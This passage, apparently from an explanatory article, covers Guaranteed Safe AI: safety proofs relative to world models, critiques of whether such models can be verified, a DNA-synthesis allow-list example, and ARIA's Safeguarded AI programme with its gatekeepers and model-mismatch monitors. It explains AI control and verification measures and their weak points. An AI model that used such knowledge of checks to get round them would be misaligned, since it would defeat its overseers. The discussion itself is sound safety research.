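A guarantee of this kind is relative to a world model, unlike the absolute guarantees that Loosemore ruled out. If the model is wrong at each step with probability at most ε, a plan proven safe in the model is safe for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^n, so the guarantee weakens as plans get longer.

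### Can anyone verify a world model?

The main objection is that the world is too complex for anyone to build a model accurate enough to support such a proof. Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies. First, the model can include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee weakens where knowledge is poor. Second, an AI capable of carrying out complicated dangerous plans would show that accurate models are possible. Third, every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

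The second reply is the weakest, because a network might predict the world well enough to carry out a dangerous plan even if no one can extract a model from it that people can inspect. The third reply is true, but an explicit assumption can still be false.

Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* develops the first reply, that the model doesn't have to be exact as long as it is a sound overapproximation. This means that whatever happens is among the possibilities the model allows. For example, a model that allows only temperatures below 50 degrees can be correct without predicting the exact temperature. If a machine is safe at every temperature below 50, the safety proof holds.

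A critic who attended the workshop where the original proposal was drafted replied that such models will be either unsound or too vague to prove anything. Another commenter asked how anyone would construct one for human psychology. For a chatbot that gives advice, for example, a model that allows every possible human reaction is sound, but it can't be used to prove any advice harmless. Excluding some reactions can make a proof possible, but someone then has to justify excluding them.

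The approach is more convincing where a designer can avoid modelling people or biology. Steve Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, gives the example of a machine that makes DNA. Predicting which sequences are dangerous would be very hard. Instead, a biosafety board could draw up a list of permitted sequences, and a verifier would only have to prove that the machine makes nothing else. The proof would cover the machine's electronics and software, and the board would remain responsible for the list. But the machine could not make anything new until the board approved it, and a general agent is useful largely because it can deal with new situations.

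### Progress to 2026

The largest test of these ideas is the Safeguarded AI programme of ARIA, a British government research funding agency. It began in 2024 under Dalrymple, and Ammann later took over as director. The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a verifying "gatekeeper".

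The plan changed before anyone had demonstrated this for a general system. In an interview with ARIA (2025), Dalrymple said the programme was probably going to select no team for its machine-learning phase, because he expected ordinary AI progress to provide many of the abilities it needed. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan from May 2026, reports that ARIA moved the £18 million for that phase into tools for mathematical modelling and proof. It also says that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

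Under the new plan, AI agents would write formal models, programs and proofs on a very large scale, and people would examine the specifications and assumptions. Ammann says that trust concentrates in these as proof becomes easier to automate. The programme is therefore also developing ways to help people find hidden assumptions, and monitors that raise an alarm when observations don't fit the model. It is due to end in 2027.

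Its first area of application is cybersecurity, which suits formal proof better than most areas do. A program's code determines what it does, so the verifier needs to model the computer and the ways an attacker can reach it, but not society. The critic of Ammann's earlier article agreed that better software security would be valuable but denied that it was an AI safety agenda. Others replied that safety depends on it, because a developer who can't protect a powerful model from theft can't control how it is used.
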